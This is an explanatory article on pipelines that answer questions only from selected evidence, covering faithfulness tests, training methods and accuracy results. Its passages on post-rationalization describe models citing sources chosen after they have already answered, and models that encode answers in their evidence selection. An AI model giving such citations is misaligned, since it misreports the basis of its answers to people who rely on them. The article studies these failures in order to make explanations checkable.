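# Answer-from-rationale pipelines: testing whether a model's cited evidence determines its answer

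## What does it mean for cited evidence to determine an answer?

An answer-from-rationale pipeline is a question-answering system with two stages. The first stage, the selector, reads a text and picks out the sentences that bear on a question. Researchers call these sentences the rationale. The second stage, the reader, receives only the question and the rationale, and produces the answer. The more common design is an end-to-end model, which takes in the whole text and answers in one step. An end-to-end model can also quote a sentence as its evidence. A person looking at the output of either system therefore sees a question, an answer and a supporting sentence, but cannot tell whether the sentence had anything to do with the answer.

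### One question, two systems

In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) built systems of both kinds at Google. In one of their examples, the question is who revived Eshmun. The passage retells the myth of Eshmun, a young man from Beirut whom Astarte saw while he was hunting in the woods. Some way further on, "the grieving goddess" revives him, so the answer is Astarte.

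The "untrusted teacher" is PaLM, a large language model that reads the whole passage, quotes the most relevant sentence and then answers. PaLM sensibly quotes the sentence about the grieving goddess, but nothing in the design forces the answer to come from that sentence. It could have given the same quotation and still worked from three other sentences, guessed Astarte because few other names appear, or recalled the myth from its training data.

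The "honest student" is a smaller model that must work in a fixed order. It first reads the passage without seeing the question and adds missing names in square brackets, so that the key sentence begins "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". It then sees the question and selects a sentence. Finally, it answers using only the question and the selected sentence. The brackets are needed because a sentence can refer to someone who is named only in a neighbouring sentence. Without them, a reader given only the selected sentence would not know the goddess's name.

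A rationale copied from the source, like the sentence itself, is extractive. A rationale the model writes in its own words is free-text, and the bracketed names are a small amount of free text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, illustrates the difference with two sentences about a race dog. The dog runs on a track in one and around its yard in the other, and the task is to spot the contradiction. An extractive rationale can only mark words in the two sentences, but a free-text one can add the missing fact: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Free text can therefore explain more, while extractive text is easier to check because anyone can find it in the source.

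### Where the idea came from

Answering only from selected text goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). Neural networks had become more accurate and harder to inspect, and Lei and colleagues worried about fields such as medicine, where a prediction can decide a patient's treatment and someone needs to be able to verify its basis. They tested their method on beer reviews with star ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. If the system predicts five stars for appearance, it should also select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A rationale had to be short and sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone should lead to nearly the same rating as the full review. The system learned which words to select by training on the ratings, without examples of good rationales.

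Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe three uses for such a rationale. First, someone contesting a decision, perhaps in a legal setting, can argue that the system wrongly ignored a passage outside the rationale, or accept the rationale but argue that it warrants a different outcome. Second, developers can use it to debug, by checking whether the selector chose the wrong text or the reader drew the wrong conclusion from the right text, since these errors need different fixes. Third, a user who doesn't know the correct answer can use the rationale to judge how far to trust the system, for example by trusting it less when the rationale consists of punctuation and filler words.

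All of these uses assume that the answer came from the rationale. The complaint "You ignored paragraph four" is fair if the model that answered never received paragraph four, but it may be false if an end-to-end model had access to the whole document and cited only paragraph two.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg had set out the vocabulary for this problem in an earlier opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge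 could get, because the more convincing it is, the less reason the judge has to look further.

Citations add a third property, correctness. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. You can check this without knowing anything about the model.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish these properties with a simple example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. In their example, the model must name the capital of Germany. The first document contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the second contains "Berlin has the best night-life". The model already has the answer in its parametric memory, the facts it retains from training, so it needs neither document.

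If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites that document, the citation is correct and faithful. Now suppose the model answers from memory and then looks for a source to cite, perhaps by matching the word "Berlin". If it picks the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it picks the second, the citation is incorrect, though a hurried reader who sees "Berlin" in the cited text may still find it plausible. Wallat and colleagues call answering first and finding a source afterwards post-rationalization, and they suspect it is common. The first two cases produce exactly the same output, so a reader can't tell them apart from the answer and citation alone.

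Their formal definition requires that the cited document be among those retrieved, support the statement, and have causally affected it. By this definition every faithful citation is also correct, which is narrower than the usual sense of "faithful". A model that misreads a document, answers wrongly because of it and then cites it has reported its source accurately, and that information is useful for debugging the model. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method for explaining predictions should work on wrong predictions too. It seems better to keep the wider sense, in which a faithful citation reports what produced the answer, and to treat correctness separately.

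Most citation checks test only correctness, meaning whether the cited source agrees with the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) explains why this can't show that the answer came from the source. A model that is good at post-rationalizing, or choosing citations after writing the answer, will choose ones that agree with the answer and score highly wherever the answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises the same worry about law and medicine, where an unfaithful citation can lend credibility to wrong information.

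Asking people to judge faithfulness does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject a popular indirect measure, whether explanations help users make better decisions. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because the nicer-looking ones go with the right answers, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model works.

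### Sufficiency and necessity

The remaining option is to experiment: change what the model sees and watch what happens to the answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, turned this into two scores that researchers still use. Let *m* be the model, *x* the full input, *r* the rationale and *j* the answer the model gave. Then *m*(*x*)_*j* is the probability that the model assigns to that answer when it sees everything. The scores are:

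sufficiency = *m*(*x*)_*j* − *m*(*r*)_*j*

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)_*j* − *m*(*x* without *r*)_*j*

Sufficiency is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the model is given only the rationale instead of the full text. Comprehensiveness, a measure of necessity, is the drop when the rationale is removed from the full text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score is good, meaning that the rationale alone preserves most of the answer's probability. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it shows that the answer lost much of its probability without the rationale.

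Take the Eshmun question with some invented probabilities. With the whole passage, a model gives "Astarte" a probability of 0.90. With only the bracketed sentence it gives 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. With that sentence removed it gives 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The rationale does well on both. Other rationales, again with invented numbers, do not:

| Rationale | Full text | Rationale only | Rationale removed | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
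|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed sentence, the only source of the fact | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Same sentence, but a later paragraph repeats the fact | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sentence without the bracketed name | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.01 |

The third rationale is necessary but not sufficient, because the model also needs a sentence that identifies the goddess. The negative score in the last row means that the model's confidence rose slightly when the supposed evidence was removed, which would be odd if that evidence had been the reason for the answer.

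The second row causes the most trouble in practice. The sentence is good evidence, but removing it changes almost nothing because the model can find the same fact elsewhere, even in different words. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a film review that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds "I'm not going to waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough to show that the review is negative, but if it is deleted, the second still shows this.

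Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect of repeated evidence in long documents with charts and tables. In one survey report, the share of voters who had seen "more mudslinging than in past elections" appears four times, twice in charts and twice in sentences. The researchers tested four models on questions for which the input held at least one extra copy of the needed fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the officially marked evidence, but became wrong when they covered every copy. Each percentage rests on only 25 to 32 answers, so the figures are rough, though the effect is large in all four models. By a standard removal test, the marked evidence would count as unnecessary in all those cases. That is true of the one location, but it doesn't mean that the model had not used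 the document.

Covering every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model read. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two places contain the same fact, covering the first, the second or both cannot settle this. Removal therefore cannot establish whether a citation to one particular copy is faithful.

Parametric memory causes a different problem for these tests. A model asked for the capital of Germany may give "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with both documents, with either one or with none. Comprehensiveness is then about zero for any citation, which is correct because the model did not need the documents. But sufficiency is also about zero, which counts as a perfect score, so the night-life sentence would pass as sufficient evidence for the capital of Germany. A good sufficiency score is informative only if the model would have been less sure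 without the rationale.

The two tests carry over to citations written by language models. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use them as a reward for choosing better citations. They work with logarithms of probabilities and reverse the sign of the sufficiency score, so that higher is better on both. When they add the two, the full-text term cancels, which leaves

reward = log *p*(statement | cited text only) − log *p*(statement | everything except the cited text)

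With the invented numbers above and natural logarithms, the reward for citing the bracketed sentence is log(0.85/0.20), or about 1.45. If a later paragraph repeats the fact, the reward drops to log(0.85/0.88), or about −0.03, even though the citation is just as correct.

One approach is to look for evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) does this for fast classifiers that pick an answer without writing any text. Its method learns from the effects of removing passages one at a time, yet it finds human-marked evidence better than removal itself does, partly because it handles duplicates and questions that the model can answer without the document. It can also find the evidence for the right answer when the model has given a wrong one. That evidence helps a person check the answer, but it cannot explain how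 the model arrived at its mistake.

The ERASER scores provide evidence about faithfulness but do not define it, as DeYoung and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed the scores. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

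In a pipeline, the answering stage never sees the full text, so its answer already comes from the rationale alone, and the whole system's sufficiency score is zero by design. Necessity is less clear-cut, because if the rationale is cut from the text, the selector will pick something else from what remains. DeYoung and colleagues regard pipelines as inherently faithful because anyone can see which snippets the answering stage received, and they do not run the two tests on them. They add in a footnote that the two stages must be independent of each other; how independent they are depends on how the pipeline is built and trained. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any other.

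## How is a pipeline that answers only from selected evidence built?

Jacovi and Goldberg write the pipeline as one function inside another. With the two stages named selector and reader, their equation is

*m*(*x*) = reader(selector(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

The text *x* is a list of words. The selector turns it into a mask, a list of the same length with a 1 for every word to keep and a 0 for every word to drop. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position, so a kept word stays unchanged and a dropped word becomes zero. In question answering, both stages also receive the question.

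The mask has to apply to the words themselves. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that modern language models represent each word by numbers that depend on all the words around it. If the selector passed on its own numbers for "goddess", they could carry information about the name Astarte from three sentences away, and the reader would have access to text outside the rationale. In a real pipeline, the reader therefore starts again from the plain words.

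### Why a yes-or-no choice is hard to learn

Neural networks usually learn by gradients. After each example, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

This calculation doesn't work with a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the selector gives the word "ruby" a score of 0.62 and keeps every word that scores above 0.5. If the score rises to 0.63, the selector still keeps "ruby", the reader sees the same text, and the error stays the same. The error changes only when the score crosses 0.5, where it jumps. The gradient at 0.62 is therefore zero and can't be used to learn whether "ruby" was worth keeping.

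Making the choice random helps in principle. If the selector keeps "ruby" with probability 0.62, the average error over all possible masks changes smoothly with that probability. But computing this average exactly would require running the reader on every mask, and a text of *n* words has 2^*n* of them. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average about 145 words, which gives more than 10^43 masks.

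### Training both stages together

Lei and colleagues estimate the average from a few randomly drawn masks. Each mask has a cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

The researchers choose the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂. Without the penalties, the selector could keep the whole review. The λ₁ term favours short rationales, and the λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases. Keeping the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from the middle of a review adds a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, because the mask switches on once and off once. Keeping six scattered words adds 6λ₁ + 12λ₂.

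To train the selector, Lei and colleagues use a version of REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the gradient of the average cost is itself an average:

gradient = average over masks *z* of [cost(*z*) × gradient of log *p*(*z* | *x*)]

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability the selector gives mask *z*. The cost is now only a multiplier, so it doesn't matter that it jumps from one mask to another. Suppose the true rating for appearance is 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. One mask keeps the phrase about the color and leads to a prediction of 0.95, a squared error of 0.0025. Another keeps a phrase about the smell and leads to 0.60, a squared error of 0.16. Leaving the penalties aside, the update pushes down the probability of the smell mask 64 times as hard, and over many reviews the selector moves towards phrases about color. The reader learns by ordinary gradients,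 because for any given mask its error changes smoothly with its parameters.

The weakness of this method is its noisy training signal. Each mask gets a single score for all its words, so it takes many samples to tell which words helped. Jain and colleagues describe the training as highly variable and sensitive to its settings. When DeYoung and colleagues trained this design without human-marked evidence, its selections on two of their datasets had no overlap with the evidence people had marked. They attributed this to the training having degenerated.

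Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the yes-or-no choice for each word with a number from 0 to 1 that can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Their selector produces two numbers, *a* and *b*, for each word, which set the shape of a probability distribution between 0 and 1. The method stretches this range, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With that range and *a* = *b* = 0.5, a word gets exactly 0 about 16% of the time, exactly 1 about 21% of the time, and a value in between otherwise.

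The gradient can now pass through because the randomness comes from a separate number *u*, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The word's value is a formula in *u*, *a* and *b*. If *u* is 0.5 in this example, the value is 0.575, and a small change in *a* or *b* slightly changes the value and therefore the error. Only values of exactly 0 or 1 give no gradient.

A word with a value of 0.575 reaches the reader at reduced strength. After training, the method uses whichever of "0", "1" and "in between" is most likely for each word, so some words can still have partial values. Bastings and colleagues count every word above zero as part of the rationale, so the reader still receives nothing from the other words. They can also set a target for how much text to keep, because the expected number of kept words can be calculated from each word's probability of being zero. They compared their method with their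 reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' method, with each keeping 7% of the words for a beer's palate. Of the words their method selected, 89.8% came from sentences that people had marked as being about the palate, compared with 80.5% for the reimplementation. This is evidence that their method makes plausible selections and is easier to train.

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) also reports unstable results with REINFORCE and uses a relaxation for whole sentences. During training, its mask values always lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the reader receives some information from every sentence. After training, the system keeps only a fixed percentage of the sentences, those with the highest scores.

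Another option is to select the evidence after the model has answered. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, split a document into sentences and have one model answer from each sentence separately. Given the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages, the model judges the claim using "Crawford married four times", then using each of the other sentences, and once using no sentence, since it can judge some claims without evidence. Training weights each attempt's error by the model's confidence in that attempt, and the weights sum to one. The model can therefore reduce its total error by being confident where the sentence is useful and unsure elsewhere. The total error is differentiable, so ordinary gradient-based training works. The final answer is the one the model is most confident in, and the sentence used for that answer is the rationale.

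That answer comes from one sentence, but the model chose the sentence because of the answer it gave, so no separate stage looks for evidence before an answer exists. Glockner and colleagues also found the method a poor fit for film reviews, which often contain evidence for both a positive and a negative verdict.

When the selector and reader are separate stages trained jointly, the selector learns to keep whatever text lowers the reader's error, which may not be good evidence. The selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of words, and the reader can learn to decode it.

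### Training the stages separately

If people have already marked the right evidence, the gradient problem doesn't arise, because no gradient has to pass between the selector and the reader. The selector is an ordinary classifier that learns to label each sentence as evidence or not, and the reader is another classifier.

For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019), 16 doctors wrote and answered 10,137 questions about 2,419 articles and marked the supporting text. Each question is about whether a treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or made no significant difference to an outcome, compared with an alternative. The articles average about 4,200 words, and the abstract contained the marked evidence only 40.5% of the time, so a selector has to search the full article.

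The selector also needs the question as input, because different questions about the same article can require different sentences. For example, one article reported no significant difference in menstrual pain between the drug infliximab and a placebo, but a significant increase in the use of painkillers. Lehman and colleagues therefore tested a selector that receives the question with each sentence. A separate model then gives the verdict from the selected sentences.

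DeYoung and colleagues built the same kind of pipeline for ERASER, including a version with the language model BERT in both stages. The two stages share no parameters, and the reader trains on evidence marked by people rather than on the selector's choices. This keeps the reader from adapting to patterns in those choices, but it also means the reader isn't trained on the selector's mistakes, which will appear in its input once the system is in use. This training also requires paying people to mark the evidence, and in medicine those people are doctors.

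Jain and colleagues avoid that expense with a method called FRESH, which needs only the correct answers. It has three parts:

1. A support model learns to classify the full text. A scoring method then assigns each word an importance, based for instance on how strongly the model's output responds to that word.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a yes-or-no choice. It can apply a simple rule, or it can be another model that learns to reproduce the rule's choices.
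3. A new classifier learns from the extracts alone, and sees only extracts when it is in use.

The extractor's selection rule affects what evidence the classifier receives. Suppose that in an invented review, "The beer had a lovely amber color but tasted awful", the word "lovely" has an importance of 0.30, "awful" 0.25, "amber" 0.15, "color" 0.10, "tasted" 0.08, and the other words less. If the extractor keeps the three highest-scoring words, the classifier gets "lovely", "amber" and "awful". If it keeps the highest-scoring run of three words, the classifier gets "lovely amber color", without the complaint about the taste. Runs of words are easier for people to read, but they can leave out evidence for the opposite view.

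Importance scores are often criticized as explanations because they may not reflect what the support model used. FRESH can still use them because the new classifier sees only the extract, although misleading scores can produce a bad extract. The rationale therefore explains the new classifier's answer but not the support model's, even when the two agree. Training a FRESH classifier won't show why an existing full-text model made a decision.

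The classifier has no access to the original text. The extractor's selections can still reflect the support model's prediction, because the extractor uses scores from that model, which has already classified the whole text.

### The honest student

All the selectors so far can only keep or drop text. Eisenstein and colleagues train their "honest student" to also write the bracketed names that the Eshmun passage needs. They had no training examples with such additions, so they used PaLM, their 540-billion-parameter teacher model, to generate the examples in three steps.

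First, PaLM rewrites each passage one sentence at a time, adding clarifications in square brackets. Its prompt contains five handwritten examples and the sentences it has already rewritten, so it can reuse a name from an earlier bracket in a later one. In an article about a painting of Venus, PaLM expanded "this painting" to "this painting [The Rokeby Venus]" and spelled out what "despite this" referred to. Information can also get lost. By the end of that article, the brackets gave the painter's surname, Velázquez, but no longer his first name.

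Second, PaLM reads a question and the marked-up passage, quotes one sentence as its explanation, and answers. The prompt includes a few solved examples from the training set, picked because their questions resemble the new one.

Third, PaLM answers the question again, this time from the quoted sentence alone.

The researchers compare both answers with the reference answer and discard the example if either has an F1 score below 0.5. F1 measures word overlap, so the check allows small differences. If the reference is "Diego Velázquez" and PaLM answers "Velázquez", its one word is correct but covers only half of the reference. This gives an F1 of 0.67, so the answer passes.

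The check on the second step removes questions that PaLM gets wrong, and the check on the third removes sentences that don't contain enough information. "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun" would probably fail the third-step check without its bracket. With both checks, there is no need to trust PaLM's explanations, because even if PaLM post-rationalized, the student can learn from a sentence that leads to the right answer on its own. But PaLM might have memorized the myth and answer "Astarte" whatever sentence it is given, in which case a useless sentence would pass.

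The student is a smaller language model, mT5-XXL, which the researchers fine-tune on the surviving examples. Its work on the Eshmun question looks like this:

| Step | What the student receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | The passage, sentence by sentence, with no question | "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun", and so on for every sentence |
| Selection | The question and the whole marked-up passage | The sentence about the revival, including its brackets |
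| Answering | The question and the selected sentence | "Astarte" |

The student writes the markup without seeing the question so that it can't tailor the markup to the answer. If it had both the question and the full passage, it could work out the answer and write it into any bracket. For example, it could change a sentence about hunting to "Eshmun [whom Astarte revived] was hunting in the woods". The selector would pick this sentence, the reader would answer "Astarte", and the pipeline would appear to have found evidence that it had written itself. Without the question, the student has to write clarifications that would help with any question about the passage.

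This restriction can leave the selected evidence incomplete. One question asks in which country a musician's troupe won a gold medal, but the passage's only sentence about the medal doesn't name the country. To make that sentence sufficient, the markup would have to add a location to every event in every passage, in case a question needed it. The student already adds an average of 31.6 clarifications to each passage in QuoRef, a set of questions that often turn on who or what a phrase refers to. It also marks up each passage from the first sentence to the last, so it can't fill in a name that appears only at the end. These limits help explain why the pipeline loses much more accuracy on QuoRef than on SQuAD, a set of simpler questions about Wikipedia passages.

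The student's answering step receives nothing from the passage except the selected text, because each step is a separate run of the model that starts from its own input. The steps do share the same parameters, unlike those in the ERASER pipelines, and the student also trains on a fourth task, answering from the full passage. The selection step is trained to match the sentence that PaLM chose, and gets no reward for helping the answering step.

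The weaker point is the text of the rationale, which the student writes out word by word with nothing forcing it to copy exactly. Its rationales matched a continuous stretch of the marked-up passage in 92.3% of cases on QuoRef and 90.6% on SQuAD. In the remaining cases, the student, which had read both the question and the full passage, changed something in the text it passed to the reader. The markup is more reliable. For more than 96% of sentences in both datasets, deleting the brackets gives back the original wording, and most of the errors are minor, such as a missing full stop. This check shows only that the original text survived, and a well-formed bracket can still contain the wrong name.

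### Pipelines made from current language models

Building a pipeline from a current language model can take just a few prompts, with one to get the evidence and another to get the answer. Whether the evidence determines the answer depends on what else the answering prompt contains. Several recent systems select evidence first but still include all or much of the text when they answer.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, built such a system for summaries and long answers that draw on several documents. The model, Google's Gemini in one version, first copies out relevant passages. The system looks for each passage in the documents and drops any that it can't find there. Next, the model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write. Finally it writes the sentences one by one, and each sentence cites the passages in its group.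 In their notation, the model chooses the next sentence to maximize

*p*(*s*_{i+1} | *s*_1 … *s*_i, *C*_{i+1})

where *s*_1 to *s*_i are the sentences so far and *C*_{i+1} is the group of passages for the next one. According to this formula, the model sees only its own earlier sentences and the selected passages. In practice, the prompt contains the documents themselves, with markers around the selected passages and everything after the last marked passage removed. The answering step is therefore not cut off. The model knows which text it is supposed to use, but it can read the surrounding text too.

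There is evidence that the model uses text outside the marked passages. Human raters found 109 sentences in the system's summaries that the cited passages did not fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the marked passage or a neighbouring one. This is a small problem for someone checking facts, because the rest of the evidence is close by, but the citations don't fully account for what the model wrote. Slobodkin and colleagues could close the gap by giving the model only the marked passages, but they would then face the problem of the grieving goddess again.

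*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) describes EVE, a system that lists items from technical documents, such as all the sensors and controllers in a machine, for use in safety analysis, and aims to leave none out. EVE asks a language model for the complete list several times with different prompts and combines the results. It then asks the model several times whether each item belongs and keeps those that get at least half the votes. This stage also merges different names for the same part.

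If each prompt finds a given item with probability *p*, and the prompts are independent, then *k* prompts find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Chen and Fleming conclude that omissions shrink exponentially with the number of prompts. In their tests, one prompt found 65.6% of the items on average and four prompts found 92.1%, but the formula gives 98.6% for four independent prompts. The prompts evidently tend to miss the same items. Voting on whether an item belongs has the same weakness, because repeating a question can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

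After these checks, EVE gives the model each item along with the original document and has it write a description. So EVE's answering step isn't cut off from the full document either. The votes give some assurance that an item is in the document, but the description can draw on any part of the document or on the model's memory, so the list of validated items shouldn't be taken as the evidence behind the descriptions. This design is reasonable for EVE's purpose, since a safety analyst needs a full account of each part.

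Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address a different fault, which is that language models misquote. Their intended use was aircraft maintenance, where mechanics must follow the approved manual exactly. They found that when existing systems mixed quoting with free writing, their quotations in technical fields could be exact less than 40% of the time.

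Their method changes how the model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). Normally the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and draws one according to these scores. When the model writes an opening square bracket, the method switches to quotation mode. The model can then choose only a token that continues the quotation word for word from one of the retrieved passages, or a closing bracket, which returns it to free writing. The method enforces this by setting every other token's score to minus infinity. If a manual contains "tighten the bolt to 25 newton metres" and no similar phrase, a model that has written "[tighten the bolt to" can continue with "25" or close the bracket, but it can't write "30".

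Anything in brackets is therefore an exact quotation. It may still mislead, because a quotation can start and stop anywhere. From "do not reuse the seal", the model could quote "[reuse the seal]". The answering step is also not limited to the quotations. A single model has access to every retrieved passage throughout and can write anything outside the brackets, so it can still post-rationalize.

Exact quotation would be more useful inside a pipeline. The honest student's selector now alters the passage's wording in 8% to 9% of rationales. If it could only copy from the marked-up passage, those rationales would also match the passage word for word, and the reader would still receive only the rationale.

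## How much accuracy is lost by answering only from the evidence?

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the honest student was almost as accurate as an end-to-end version of the same model on one dataset, but much less accurate on another. The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, followed by F1.

| System | SQuAD | QuoRef |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | 83.2 / 92.8 | 80.4 / 85.8 |
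| Pipeline with bracketed names | 82.2 / 91.7 | 68.2 / 74.5 |
| Pipeline without bracketed names | 82.2 / 91.7 | 51.9 / 58.9 |
| PaLM, the teacher, reading the whole passage | 73.7 / 86.2 | 57.9 / 66.7 |

The pipeline loses one point of exact match on SQuAD. On QuoRef, which has many indirect references, it loses 12.2 points with the brackets and 28.5 without them, so the brackets recover 57% of the loss. They make no difference on SQuAD, where far fewer sentences need them.

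The pipeline also beats PaLM on both datasets, although PaLM is much larger, produced the pipeline's training examples and was given the whole passage. Fine-tuning on the task evidently mattered more here than access to the full text.

These results date from 2022, when a one-point loss on SQuAD was unusually small. Eisenstein and colleagues report that earlier methods, which also learned to select text without human-marked evidence, had lost 10 to 20 points of F1 on that dataset.

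### Where the honest student goes wrong

Most of the pipeline's wrong answers start with a rationale that doesn't contain the right answer. The reader then often makes up the missing detail.

Some questions can't be answered from a single sentence, such as the one about the musician's troupe and its gold medal. The pipeline has to select one continuous stretch of text, so it can't pick two distant sentences without the text between them.

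Other sentences refer to something without mentioning it. One question asks which competition the composer Ravel entered for the last time in 1905. The selected sentence says Ravel "competed for the last time, causing a furore". A bracket can easily follow "she" or "this painting", but this sentence has no noun or pronoun for the competition, and the markup did not name it.

The student also makes plain selection mistakes. When asked which entity has a monopoly on initiating legislation in the European Union, it chose a sentence about the Parliament's power to censure the Commission, although the passage contained the words "the Commission has a monopoly on initiating legislation".

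Depending on their type, these errors need a rationale made of several separate pieces, richer markup, or a better selector. The markup can already handle quite difficult cases. In one film plot, it expanded "The three" to "The three [Jason, Daniel, and Mikey]", so a single sentence could answer a question about which three characters go to a bar.

### Losses in earlier classifiers

Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for three older designs: the jointly trained systems of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH, which trains a new classifier on extracts. They measured the loss as a percentage increase in error:

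increase = 100 × (pipeline error − full-text error) / full-text error

| Task | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 2 grades | 23 | 3 | 90 |
| Film-review sentences, 3 grades | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| Film-review sentences, 5 grades | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| News topics (AG News) | 33 | 199 | 50 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 37 | 85 | 10 |
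| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 31 | 75 | 0 |
| Film reviews (Movies) | 160 | – | 20 |
| Beer reviews | 38 | 14 | – |

The increase in errors ranges from zero to 199%, or nearly three times as many, with a median of 20%. The honest student makes 6% more exact-match errors than its end-to-end version on SQuAD and 62% more on QuoRef.

The table can't be used to rank the three methods. Jacovi and Goldberg took the numbers from earlier papers where they could, and those papers used different neural networks and kept different amounts of text. Each pipeline is compared with a full-text model of equivalent architecture, but that architecture can differ between cells. The same loss of accuracy also produces a larger percentage when the full-text model makes fewer errors. Losing ten points of accuracy increases errors by 200% if the full-text model's error rate is 5%, but by only 25% if it is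 40%.

A small loss isn't always a good sign either. MultiRC's questions are supposed to require at least two sentences, yet Glockner and colleagues reached 66.8% accuracy with a model that answers from one sentence, and 69.1% when they also trained it on marked evidence. BERT got 67.7% with the full text. To find out why, they grouped the 4,848 test questions by how many of three single-sentence models had answered them correctly. Full-text BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the questions that all three got right, and 11.8 on those that none did. BERT apparently did little combining of sentences even with the full text, so it lost little accuracy when limited to one.

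On film reviews, by contrast, accuracy fell from 90.1% with the full text to 60.6% with one sentence, or to 85.8% when the model was trained on marked evidence. One negative review praises the actors and a subplot for four sentences before concluding that "the film ultimately fails". Any of those four sentences alone would lead a reader to the wrong verdict.

### What happens with current language models

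No direct repeat of the honest student's test on a current language model seems to exist, with the same model answering once from the full text and once from only the sentences that a selector chose. The recent comparisons mostly use whole pages or longer passages. They do, however, often include a useful extra condition, in which the model receives exactly the evidence that people marked as correct. This makes it possible to split the loss in two:

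full − selected = (full − marked) + (marked − selected)

Each term is an accuracy. The first bracket is the effect of removing everything except the right evidence, and the second is the accuracy lost by selecting evidence imperfectly.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, tested nine models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and other content in PDF documents. The models saw images of the pages, and a search tool chose the three retrieved pages. These are the accuracies, in percent, for five of the models:

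| Model | No document | Marked pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 79.1 with the whole document to 74.9 with only the retrieved pages. Removing the rest of the document would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points if the selection had been perfect, but imperfect selection lowered it by 6.8 points. All nine models did better with the marked pages than with the whole document. Only the three strongest did clearly better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages, and five did worse with the whole document.

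In the all-pages condition, the models read documents longer than eight pages in batches rather than end to end and then combined their findings, so some of the loss may come from that procedure. Limiting the evidence to pages is also much less restrictive than limiting it to sentences.

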